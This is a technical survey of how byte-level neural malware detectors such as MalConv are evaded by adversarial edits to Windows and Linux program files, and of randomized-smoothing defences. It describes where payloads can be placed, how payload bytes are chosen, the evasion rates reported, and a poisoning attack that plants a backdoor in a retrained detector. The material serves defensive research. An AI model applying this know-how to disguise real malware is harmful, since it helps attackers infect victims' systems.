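# Adversarial malware examples and smoothing defences for byte-level malware detectors

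## Malware detectors that read raw bytes

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. Anti-virus products have traditionally recognised it by signatures, which are hand-written rules that match byte patterns from known malicious files. Signatures work quickly and reliably on malware that analysts have already studied, but they usually miss new malware, so the field turned towards machine learning. One line of research trains neural networks directly on the bytes of a program file. These networks classify ordinary files well, but a malware author can easily make them classify a malicious file as benign by adding or changing bytes that don't affect what the program does. The edited file is called an adversarial malware example. Randomized smoothing, a defence that came from image recognition, is meant to reduce the effect of such edits.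 A network classifies many altered or partial copies of the file, and the majority verdict is used. Some versions come with a proof that no edit below a stated size can change that verdict.

A detector can learn from what a program does or from what its file contains. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated virtual machine and records its behaviour. This is slow, and Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that some malware can detect when it is being analysed and changes its behaviour. Static detection, which raw-byte networks use, judges the file without running it. It takes much less computation, but it cannot reveal code that the program downloads or unpacks only when it runs.

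Other static detectors start from features that engineers have chosen. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows detectors, uses a well-known set of 2,381 numbers per file as its baseline. The numbers describe the functions that the program imports, its header fields, its sections and how random its bytes look. They also include string statistics, such as counts of file paths, web addresses and registry keys, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). A gradient-boosted decision tree (GBDT), which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then uses the numbers to classify the file as malicious or benign.

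Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, call the alternative an end-to-end detector, a network that takes in the bytes and learns its own features during training. This saves engineers from designing features by hand, which they would have to keep doing as malware authors adapt. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, remarked that reverse engineering a single program can take experienced analysts weeks. However, the network starts with no knowledge of the file format. It can tell only from the surrounding bytes whether a byte value is part of an instruction, a letter in a message or a pixel in an icon.

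### The Portable Executable format

A Windows program is stored as a Portable Executable (PE) file. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, describes the file's parts in order. The file starts with the DOS header and stub, a small program kept for compatibility with older systems. An attacker can overwrite all of the DOS header except the letters MZ at its start and a pointer to the PE header. The PE header and the Optional Header hold the metadata needed by the loader, the part of the operating system that copies a program into memory and starts it. A section table then gives the position of each section in the file. The sections hold the program's content, with compiled code in .text, global variables in .data, and icons and other resources in .rsrc.

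Each section must start at a multiple of the file alignment, a value set in the Optional Header, so a section that does not fill its last block leaves unused bytes before the next one. With an alignment of 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of content takes up 1,536 and leaves 236 unused. The file may also contain bytes after the last section, called the overlay, which the loader ignores. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) include both the unused space and the overlay among the places where an attacker can write without breaking the program.

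The headers locate everything by pointers, so only the DOS header has a fixed place and the rest of the file can be in almost any order. A detector therefore has to recognise an informative pattern wherever it appears in the file, and this requirement shaped the design of the first successful raw-byte network.

### MalConv

Raff and colleagues called that network MalConv. Six years later, in *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) still treated it as the state of the art for raw-byte input and built their defence on it.

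MalConv takes a fixed-length input of about two million bytes (2 MB). According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), it pads shorter files with a special symbol and truncates longer ones. The first layer, the embedding, replaces each byte with a vector of eight numbers from a table learned in training. Byte values are labels, so 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200, but feeding them in directly would imply that they are quantities.

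MalConv then applies a gated convolution. A convolutional filter is a set of weights that responds strongly to one kind of pattern. MalConv applies each filter to consecutive, non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes, so two million bytes give 4,000 windows. Each of the 128 filters has a partner. The filter computes a response to the window and sets it to zero if it is negative (ReLU). The partner uses the sigmoid function σ to compute a number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the two, so the partner controls how much of the response passes through.

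Global max pooling then keeps, for each filter, only the largest of its 4,000 outputs. Write zⱼ for the embedded bytes of window j, and aᵢ and bᵢ for the weights of filter i and its partner. Leaving out constant terms, the value that survives for filter i is

hᵢ = maxⱼ [ ReLU(aᵢ · zⱼ) × σ(bᵢ · zⱼ) ]

A final, fully connected part of the network combines the 128 values into a score f(x), the estimated probability that the file x is malware. In the notation of *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), the network classifies x as malware when f(x) ≥ 0.5.

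The pooling step keeps each filter's maximum response but discards its position, so MalConv is insensitive to the order of the file's contents. Raff and colleagues also preferred the maximum to an average because a sign of malware may occur only once in a file, and averaging over thousands of harmless windows would dilute it. Using the maximum also helps an attacker. At most 128 windows determine the classification, which is 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a full-length input, and one window with a strong enough response replaces the previous maximum whatever the rest of the file contains. Padding aside, bytes added at the end can raise a filter's maximum but never lower it, so they mislead the network by activating filters that count towards "benign".

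After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on benign and on malicious files) of 88.1% and 89.6% on two test sets from different sources. After training on two million files, it reached 94.0% and 90.9%. In an analysis of 224 files, 58 to 61% of the byte windows on which MalConv based its verdicts were in the PE header, and most of the rest were in code, data and resources.

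In the 2017 paper, Raff and colleagues also tried training on separate pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Accuracy reached 95% at best but often fell to between 65 and 80% on new data, and averaging the verdicts on several random pieces did not help. Much of a malicious program is ordinary code that any program might contain, yet every piece of it is labelled "malicious" in training, so the network memorises the training pieces. Later defences that vote over chunks of a file have the same problem with noisy labels.

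### Input length, MalConvGCT and AvastConv

MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file because memory is limited. Training has to store intermediate results for every position in the file, and a batch of 256 files at that length took 128 GB of GPU memory. Most later researchers cut the input further. In the 2018 edition of EMBER, a standard dataset, 14.2% of files exceed 2 MB, and the largest is 271 MB. An attacker can also exploit the cap by moving malicious code past the point where the network stops reading.

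Raff and colleagues removed the cap in 2020. Their method relies on max pooling, where only the window that gives each filter its maximum influences how training adjusts the weights, so the other windows need not be stored. A first pass goes through the file piece by piece to find these maximum windows. A second pass then trains on them alone, joined into one short sequence. Memory use fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, and the time for one pass over the training data fell from about 21 and a half hours to 70 minutes. Accuracy hardly changed (91.14% against 91.27%), so the benefit of reading the extra bytes was that malware could no longer hide content beyond the cap.

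The savings paid for a more elaborate network, which the 2020 paper calls "MalConv with GCG" and later authors call MalConvGCT or MalConv2. Plain MalConv cannot relate distant parts of a file to each other. Encryption routines are suspicious in a program that also rewrites the user's files and much less so in one that never touches them, but the two pieces of evidence may lie far apart. MalConvGCT therefore has two branches. One summarises the whole file in a context vector g. The other extracts features, and a gate multiplies the feature vector v at each position by

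σ( v · tanh(Wᵀg) )

where W is a learned matrix. The factor lies between 0 and 1, so the context can suppress a feature that is harmless in this particular file. Accuracy on EMBER 2018 rose to 93.29%. AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, rose from 97.19% to 98.04%, which still left it short of the 99.6% that hand-made features achieved. Practical limits persist too: *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024) gives the maximum for MalConv2 as 16 MB.

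AvastConv, from researchers at the anti-virus company Avast, takes up to 512 KB. It has four convolutional layers with narrow filters, whereas MalConv has one layer with wide filters. It pools by averaging, so every part of the file affects the result, and its designers found this clearly better than max pooling. Raff and colleagues switched to max pooling so that they could train the network on files of any length, and got an accuracy of only 85.8%. This is weak evidence against the original design, because they changed both the pooling and the file sizes and never ran the averaging version on long files.

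### Adversarial malware examples

Let x be a malicious file that a detector f catches, so that f(x) ≥ 0.5. An adversarial malware example is a file x′ that behaves like x when it runs, but f(x′) < 0.5. The definition excludes benign programs that look malicious, since a malware author has nothing to gain from them.

Research on such attacks began with images. Someone who attacks an image classifier may alter any or all of the pixels, provided that a person sees no difference. Nobody inspects a program file that way, so x′ need not resemble x at all, as Gibert and colleagues note. Researchers often limit the number of altered bytes anyway, though some of the attacks in *EXE-Bench* inject whole megabytes. The malware author must instead keep the program working, and one wrong byte in an instruction can crash it. In practice, attackers keep to edits that the rules of the PE format make harmless,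 such as writing in the overlay. A byte can't be changed faintly in the way that a pixel can be made slightly darker, so the natural measure of an attack is how many bytes it adds or replaces.

How well an attack can work depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute the gradient, which is how the score would respond to a small change in each embedded byte. The attacker must then convert the result to a real byte value, because the embedding table has only one entry per byte value. A score-based attacker can submit files, read f(x), and keep only the edits that lower it. Ponte and colleagues ran their benchmark attacks this way, using a genetic algorithm that produced ten variants per round and stopped after at most 500 queries. A label-based attacker sees only "benign" or "malicious", and so cannot tell whether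 an edit has brought a file closer to being labelled benign. An attacker with no access to the detector can prepare files against a substitute and hope that they also fool the real one. Saha and colleagues assume a white-box attacker when they assess their defence, because they think a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker.

Three datasets recur in this research. *EMBER* (2018) supplies features from 1.1 million Windows files, 900,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. Gibert and colleagues trained their smoothed detectors on BODMAS. PACE, which Saha and colleagues gathered in August 2022, holds about 15,500 benign programs from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET. It was needed because copyright prevented EMBER's publishers from releasing the benign programs themselves, and a raw-byte network cannot train on a table of features.

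### Raw-byte detectors in 2026

Raw-byte networks have not replaced hand-made features. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same files from 2017 or earlier and scored each from 0 to 1 on several measures. The table gives the results for the feature-based model and three raw-byte networks without smoothing. The first two scores are F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Robustness is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of bytes the attacker changes.

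| Detector | Input | F1 on the test set | F1 on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | hand-made features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| AvastConv | first 512 KB | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

MalConv matches the feature-based model on files like those it trained on but falls far behind it on newer files and under attack. BBDNN, a deeper network from 2019, appears to be an exception, but its robustness may be due in large part to its short input. It reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so it misses both the bytes that an attack inserts after that point and any malicious code there. AvastConv's figures probably reflect one unlucky training run more than the architecture, since a version that the same researchers trained on files with randomly deleted bytes scored 0.97 on the test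 set.

Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, fine-tuned a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and reached 98.35% accuracy, against 95.71% for MalConv2 and 97.98% for an Avast network. All three read only the first 50,000 bytes of each file, so they again miss malicious code placed after that point. The transformer also raised false alarms on 14.24% of the benign files whose bytes look most random, as they do after compression or encryption.

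Commercial products do not rely on a single model. Vendors disclose little, but Ponte and colleagues infer from public documents that a typical product checks signatures first, then applies a static model, and runs dynamic analysis last. The first two steps take fractions of a second and the last often takes several seconds, so products can save time by running dynamic analysis only on files the static model is unsure about. Their own reconstruction uses a GBDT on EMBER features as the static model. A raw-byte network, where a vendor has one, would presumably be used at the same step. Fooling it does not defeat the whole product, but a file it confidently scores as benign skips dynamic analysis.

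## How malware files are edited to look benign

An attacker who edits a malicious program must keep everything the program uses when it runs or replace it with an equivalent. *Adversarial EXEmples* treats each edit as a function h that takes the original file x and some choices t, such as the values of appended bytes, and returns a file h(x, t) that behaves like x. The attacker looks for the t that gives the lowest malware score f(h(x, t)). An attack therefore needs a place in the file where bytes can safely change and a method of choosing the new bytes. Researchers call the bytes that the attacker adds or changes the payload, a word that elsewhere in security often means the malicious code itself.

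Where the edits are made matters to a defence that classifies a file from many partial copies. A small contiguous payload appears in only a few chunks of the file, while scattered changes can appear in nearly all of them. It also matters whether an edit shifts the rest of the file, because one byte inserted near the start moves every later byte.

### Overwriting and appending

A patch attack overwrites existing bytes and leaves the file's length unchanged. The smallest patch attacks edit the DOS header, since Windows ignores nearly all of it. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) changed 58 consecutive bytes there. *Adversarial EXEmples* later extended the attack to the stub that follows the header and named the larger version Full DOS. A defender can easily undo such edits by replacing the altered header with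 a standard one, as Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge.

Patch attacks can also fill the slack, the unused space after a section's content. The malware tested in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* had about 2,000 bytes of slack per file on average. This space is spread across several gaps, so the payload must be split into several pieces.

An insertion attack adds new bytes, most simply by appending them in the overlay, after the last section. The payload is contiguous and can be almost any length, and no existing bytes move. The main limit is the network's maximum input size. Of 200 malicious files in the same 2018 study, 13% were already longer than MalConv's 2 MB limit, so anything appended to them would have fallen outside its input. Appending also leaves the original bytes unchanged, so the payload has to outweigh the evidence of malware in them.

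### Making room inside the file

An attacker can instead inject the payload nearer the front of the file, where the bytes have the most influence on MalConv's score. *Adversarial EXEmples* introduced two such attacks, Extend, which enlarges the DOS header, and Shift, which moves the sections back and writes the payload in front of the first one. Both correct the pointers in the headers so that the file still loads correctly. GAMMA, an earlier attack from the same research group, can add new sections filled with content from benign programs. According to a summary by Gibert and colleagues, Yuste and colleagues enlarged the unused gaps inside the file, known as code caves, and optimised the bytes in them.

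Because of file alignment, the space in front of a section comes in blocks, typically of 512 bytes. This does little to limit attackers, because a 1,024-byte payload between the headers and the sections is enough to evade raw-byte networks, according to Gibert and colleagues.

Injection shifts the bytes that follow it, so a position-by-position comparison of the two files finds far more changes than the payload alone. *RAMP* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors that vendors retrain regularly, shows in a diagram that an injection of k bytes moves a section from position o to o + k. In a file of one million bytes, injecting 1,024 bytes near the front could make hundreds of thousands of positions differ. The edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other, would be only 1,024 plus the edits needed to correct a few pointers.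 A proof based on the number of differing positions therefore gives little protection against injection, even when the payload is short.

Injection also changes how MalConv divides the file. MalConv uses 500-byte windows, so injecting 512 bytes shifts all later content by one window and 12 bytes. Every later window then holds a slightly different stretch of the program, even if it contains no payload.

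### Rewriting instructions

The edits above leave the program's code unchanged. Lucas and colleagues (2021) changed the code itself, using two techniques. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) summarises them. In-place replacement exchanges instructions for equivalent ones of the same length, or swaps the processor registers that a function uses. Displacement moves a piece of code to another part of the file and leaves a jump instruction to it in the original place. The attacker can't set each byte freely, because the new bytes must still form valid instructions with the same effect. But the changes can be anywhere in the code, so almost any chunk of it may contain some.

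Packing goes further by compressing or encoding the whole program and storing it inside another program, which unpacks the original when run. This changes nearly every byte of the original, so packing is too coarse for small adjustments to a detector's score.

| Kind of edit | Bytes written | In one piece? | Does existing content move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the DOS header | 58 or more | nearly | no |
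| Overwriting slack | up to about 2,000 on average | no | no |
| Appending | 500 to 10,000 in the early studies | yes | no |
| Making room inside | often a multiple of 512 | usually | yes, everything after the payload |
| Rewriting instructions | depends on the amount of code | no | only displaced code |

### How attackers choose the payload

Appending random bytes is the natural baseline, and it has almost no effect. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* appended up to 10,000 random bytes to malicious files, and none of the files evaded any of three versions of MalConv. Extra length alone has no effect, so an attack depends on which bytes it appends.

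The cheapest source of better bytes is benign software. The attacker copies parts of ordinary programs into the malicious file and needs to know nothing about the network. GAMMA refines this by adjusting how much to copy from each benign program. It minimises

f(h(x, t)) + λ C(t)

where C(t) is the number of injected bytes and λ sets how heavily the search penalises length. With a large λ the search settles for a short payload and a somewhat higher malware score.

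An attacker who has the network's weights can use the gradient, but only indirectly. Byte values are labels, so the score has no gradient with respect to a byte, only with respect to the byte's vector in the embedding table. The attacker computes how that vector should change, then finds a real byte whose vector is close to the changed one.

*Adversarial EXEmples* illustrates the problem with vectors of two numbers. Suppose that byte 0 has the vector (1, 2) and byte 1 has (1, 5), and that the gradient moves the first vector to (1, 4.5). No byte has this vector, so the attacker writes byte 1, whose vector is the nearest. The score at (1, 5) may differ from the score at (1, 4.5), and with hundreds of bytes these differences can add up until the finished file no longer evades the detector.

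Papers differ in how they convert the altered vectors back to bytes. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* converts one byte at a time. For each position, it considers only byte values whose vectors lie in the direction that should lower the score, and picks the one closest to the line along the gradient. It repeats this over the whole payload. The payload always consists of real bytes, but each position needs its own gradient computation in every round. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, change all the payload's vectors without restricting them to those of real bytes, and convert them to bytes only after the network's classification changes. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* uses a faster variant that computes the gradient once and changes the whole payload in a single step.

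An attacker who replaces instructions with equivalent ones cannot simply write the nearest byte. *Adversarial EXEmples* describes how Sharif and colleagues instead made random equivalent changes to the code and kept only those that moved the file's vectors in the direction of the gradient.

Attackers who see only the detector's score can search for payloads with a genetic algorithm. It inserts each of a set of random payloads into the malware, submits the results to the detector and keeps the payloads with the lowest scores. It then mixes pairs of them, alters a few values at random and scores the new set, repeating the process until it reaches a limit on the number of queries. This also works against decision trees, which have no gradient. Some attacks instead use reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of edits, such as adding a section and then renaming another.

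### Why small payloads work

Demetrio and colleagues asked which bytes MalConv bases its verdicts on. They used a technique called integrated gradients, which compares a file x with a neutral baseline b and gives each input i the value

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The calculation moves gradually from the baseline to the real file and adds up each input's effect on the score along the way. The values for all inputs sum to the difference between the real file's score and the baseline's. The baseline was an empty file. A file full of zero bytes would have been a poor choice, because MalConv already gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

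The PE header and the Optional Header contributed more to the network's decision than any other part of the malware. Even the DOS header had some influence, although most of its bytes are the same in every Windows program and don't affect what the program does. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that the network learns nothing meaningful from code and data. Their own chart doesn't fully support this, since the code section also contributed a large share. Their attack is better evidence that the network relies on irrelevant bytes, because changing 58 bytes of the DOS header made 52 of 60 malicious files pass as benign.

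*Adversarial Malware Binaries* also found that the score is most sensitive to the first bytes of a file, partly because files differ in length. Only long files have anything at position 900,000, so during training the network receives informative bytes more often near the front.

Max pooling explains why a payload can also work elsewhere in a file. Kreuk and colleagues plotted the filters' average response along one file and saw the maximum move to the payload after they added it. They then moved payloads from the end of the file to the middle, and every file still evaded detection. A payload of 500 to 999 bytes was enough to cover one complete window, and allowing up to 2,500 bytes did not increase the evasion rate.

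Altering slack bytes can evade detection with fewer changes than appending bytes. On the version of MalConv released with the EMBER dataset, *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* changed 291 slack bytes per file on average and evaded detection about as often as with 500 appended bytes. Slack bytes share a window with existing content, so altering a few can build on the response that the neighbouring bytes already produce, while an appended payload has to produce a strong response mostly by itself.

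Hrdonka and Jureček tested which patterns make a file look benign to a MalConv they had trained on Linux programs. With text strings that are common in benign programs and rare in malware, about 67% of files evaded detection. The rate was 14% with text from the manual pages of ordinary Linux commands, and only 4% with machine code from the same commands, the same as with random bytes. The strings worked equally well when they came from benign programs outside the training set, so the network had not just memorised particular files.

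Adding benign material to malware rarely evades detection by itself. When Hrdonka and Jureček placed malware behind a complete benign program, only 1.3% of files evaded detection, because the original malware was still there and still produced strong responses. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* appended the first 10,000 bytes of benign Windows programs, including their headers, and evaded the two networks trained on large datasets in only 1% and 2% of cases.

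A different architecture removes some of these weaknesses. *Adversarial EXEmples* also attacked a deeper network by Johns and by Coull and colleagues, whose five layers of convolution and pooling preserve information about where a pattern occurs. All the attacks worked well on MalConv, but only Extend and Shift, which move existing content, worked well on the deeper network. Because the deeper network is sensitive to position, a payload at the end of the file was less useful against it, but moving the existing content probably misled it more easily.

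### Results against undefended networks

The table gives the main results against undefended versions of MalConv. Evasion is the share of malicious files that the network classified as benign after the attack.

| Study | Edit | Bytes changed | Evasion | Reported check that edited files ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreuk and colleagues | appending or slack | 500–999 | about 99% | yes, behaviour compared |
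| *Adversarial Malware Binaries* | appending | 10,000 | 60% | none |
| *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* | appending | 10,000 | 1%, 33% and 71% on three networks | none |
| *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* | slack | 291 and 1,117 on average | 15% and 28% on two networks | none |
| Demetrio and colleagues | DOS header | 58 | 87% | none |
| Hrdonka and Jureček | several, on Linux files | varies | 68% | none |

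The networks differ too much for these percentages to show which attack is better. Kreuk and colleagues took their training malware from a Microsoft dataset whose files have no PE headers, and their benign files from an ordinary Windows installation. They do not mention removing the headers from the benign files. If they left those headers in, the network could have learned to associate headers with benign software. The malware they edited did have headers, so it may have been unusually easy to disguise.

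*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* reimplemented the attack behind the 60% result, but none of the modified files evaded its networks. During the attack, some bytes cycled through the same few values without settling. Its networks marked the empty space after a file with a special symbol, as the original MalConv does, whereas *Adversarial Malware Binaries* used zeros. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* also had only about 13,000 files, half of them for training, and its network missed 15% of unmodified malware on average. The failed replication does not show that appending is harmless, because the paper that reported it also tested a single-step attack that succeeded.

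That attack was unexpectedly more successful against networks trained on more data. It evaded the network trained on about 8,600 files 1% of the time, the EMBER network 33% of the time, and the network trained on 12.5 million files 71% of the time. The study's explanation is that the larger network had learned more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient gave more useful guidance about the whole payload. *Adversarial EXEmples*, which recomputed the gradient repeatedly, found that the size of the training set made little difference to robustness, so the pattern may be limited to single-step attacks. In tests with 104 malicious files, its attacks could evade most of its networks by changing roughly 2% of the input bytes.

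Payloads often work in other files but rarely against other networks. Kreuk and colleagues inserted payloads made for one file into another, and 75% of the resulting files still evaded the same detector. In the 2018 tests, at most 2 of 400 files that evaded one version of MalConv also evaded a version with different training data. Both versions had the same architecture, so an attacker who makes payloads using a substitute network can't count on them to evade the real detector, at least with a single-step attack.

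Hrdonka and Jureček report that Lucas and colleagues evaded commercial anti-virus products at rates of up to 85% by rewriting instructions. Gibert and colleagues report that, in a later study, Lucas's group reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 25% by combining replacement and displacement. Attacks that combine many kinds of edit have had very uneven results against MalConv. Hrdonka and Jureček list one from 2024 that succeeded 11% of the time and one from 2022 that succeeded almost always, mainly by adding benign strings to sections.

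### Whether the edited files still worked

An evasion rate means little if the edited malware no longer runs. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, distinguish three increasingly strict standards for an edited file: it is valid under the format's rules, it starts, and it keeps its full malicious function. A file can meet one standard and still fail the next. Few studies of raw-byte networks have tested for the strictest.

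Kreuk and colleagues are an exception because they compared graphs of each program's behaviour before and after the edit and found them identical. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* relied on the argument that the loader ignores appended bytes. This is convincing for appending, but less so for edits that move content and correct pointers, where a small mistake can stop the program from loading. The *Adversarial EXEmples* researchers used a Windows 10 virtual machine to develop and debug their edits but did not run every edited file.

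*Adversarial EXEmples* reviews two earlier attacks, AIMED and AEG, that ran each new version in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and discarded those that failed. This takes far more time than using only edits believed to be safe. Whether this check is needed depends on the edit. One reinforcement-learning attack had no such check, although one of its edits changed where the program starts and could make it crash.

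### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Hrdonka and Jureček extend this research to the Executable and Linkable Format (ELF), the format Linux uses for programs. An ELF file has different headers from a PE file but, like a PE file, has padding, optional sections and room at the end. Their tool chooses among 12 kinds of edit, keeps the versions with the lowest malware scores and edits those again. It can remove sections that the program does not need and move a block of the program from the front to the back. Deletion and reordering are therefore relevant to a defence, as well as insertion.

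Filling existing padding and appending data, which the researchers consider the safest edits, gave an evasion rate of 50%. Enlarging the padding and moving blocks gave 55%, and changing sections gave 65%. Swapping instructions and registers gave 0%, which contrasts sharply with the results of Lucas and colleagues. The tool tried only a few random swaps per file and kept the best, so this result is better evidence about unguided rewriting than about rewriting in general. The training set was small, with 441 malicious and 441 benign files. The researchers leave fuller tests of whether the edited programs run to future work.

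Earlier attacks on ELF files had mixed success. A 2023 attack evaded the FireEyeNet network with 77% of files but MalConv with only 8%. ADVeRL-ELF, a 2025 attack, inserted instructions that have no effect into the code of programs for ARM processors, which are common in household devices. It succeeded in 59.5% of cases against an 18-layer convolutional network.

Attackers on Windows can now work with less information. Li and colleagues (2025), cited in *PhantomCall* (2026), presented an attack that uses only the detector's label and aims to change as little of the file as possible.

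Detectors with hand-made features are also vulnerable. Dautartas and colleagues added entries to the list of Windows functions that a program imports, without removing any. Adding twenty imports reduced the share of malware their detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. The attacker could also choose which kind of benign software, such as an office tool, the malware would resemble, and this succeeded for 99% of the files that evaded detection. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026), a combination of edits evaded random forests, which are collections of decision trees, up to 90% of the time before the researchers strengthened the forests.

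*RAMP* describes an attack on the files a vendor uses to retrain a raw-byte detector. The attacker can add a limited number of edited programs to these files, but cannot change labels or control training. The aim is for the updated detector to label any malware containing a chosen byte pattern as benign while still classifying other files normally. The attacker edits the programs with the same kinds of injection used in ordinary evasion attacks and needs only the detector's scores from before the update.

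## Randomized smoothing for images and why it fits bytes badly

Randomized smoothing uses large random changes to mask small deliberate ones. The defender makes many noisy copies of an input, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each copy, and takes the majority class as the verdict. This voting system is called the smoothed classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee for smoothed image classifiers, and Li and colleagues then proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the strongest guarantee that Gaussian noise can give when only the base classifier's votes are known. *RRISE* (2026), a proposal for faster certification, still uses their formula.

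The proof treats the base classifier as a black box, so it works for a network of any size or design. Exact methods, which analyse a network's internal computations, had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations by 2019. Smoothing's generality also makes it attractive for malware detectors, because a defender could in principle apply it to MalConv as easily as to an image network.

### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

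An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. To make a noisy copy, the defender adds to every number a separate random draw ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c )

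Suppose that f returns the top class with probability p, which must be above one half. With two classes, g gives the same verdict for every image within a distance R of x, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. An attacker within that radius could change one colour value from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, but not two, a distance of √2 or about 1.41. The attacker could instead change a thousand values by about 9 brightness levels each, out of 255.

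The proof asks how badly an attack could turn out. If the attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well, and the old and new clouds overlap. The defender knows only that f returns the top class on a share p of the old cloud. The worst possible f with that property divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that moving the cloud carries as many copies as possible across it. Even then, f returns the top class on the new cloud with probability

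Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. In the example above, an attack of length 1 leaves at least Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, of the votes with the original class. The share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without further information about f, since for any larger move some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its verdict. With more than two classes the same formula is safe to use, because it assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival.

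The defender can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the top class and a fresh set of 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.15. If 99 out of 100 agree, the bound is about 0.91 and the radius is 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays below 1, so the radius R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

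The base classifier needs training on noisy images because its votes are predictions on noisy images. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of unattacked images correctly. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Later work did much better. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of about 0.5.

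Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, the 50,000 images of the usual test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE*. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating the noise's effect instead of sampling it. Classifying an image without certifying the result took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

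### Hiding pixels at random

Gaussian smoothing protects against small changes spread over many pixels. An attacker may instead change a few pixels completely, and the natural measure of such an attack is the L0 distance, the number of pixels that differ. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) presents a smoothing method designed for this case. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each copy of the image and replaces the rest with a NULL symbol that is distinct from every colour.

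Suppose that an image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them. If a copy keeps none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the copy that the original image would have produced, and so is its vote. The attack can therefore change the share of votes for any class by at most the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The verdict is certified if the top class has a vote share above 0.5 + Δ. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With 45 pixels kept and 8 changed, Δ is about 0.38, so the top class needs more than 88% of the votes. With 12 changed pixels, Δ passes 0.5 and even a unanimous vote proves nothing.

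This argument depends only on whether a pixel's value has changed, not on how far it has moved. It therefore works just as well for inputs whose values have no order, which is why it later became a starting point for defences on files.

On MNIST, the method classified 96.7% of digits correctly and certified at least half of them against any change to 8 pixels. On ImageNet, it classified 61% of images correctly, and the median certified change was 16 pixels. It lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The setting with the best median there, 7 pixels, was 78% accurate, while the same kind of network without smoothing was 93% accurate. The base classifier also memorised its training images, scoring 99% on them and 74% on new ones, even though it saw a different random selection of pixels each time. Raff and colleagues had met a similar problem when they trained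 on pieces of program files.

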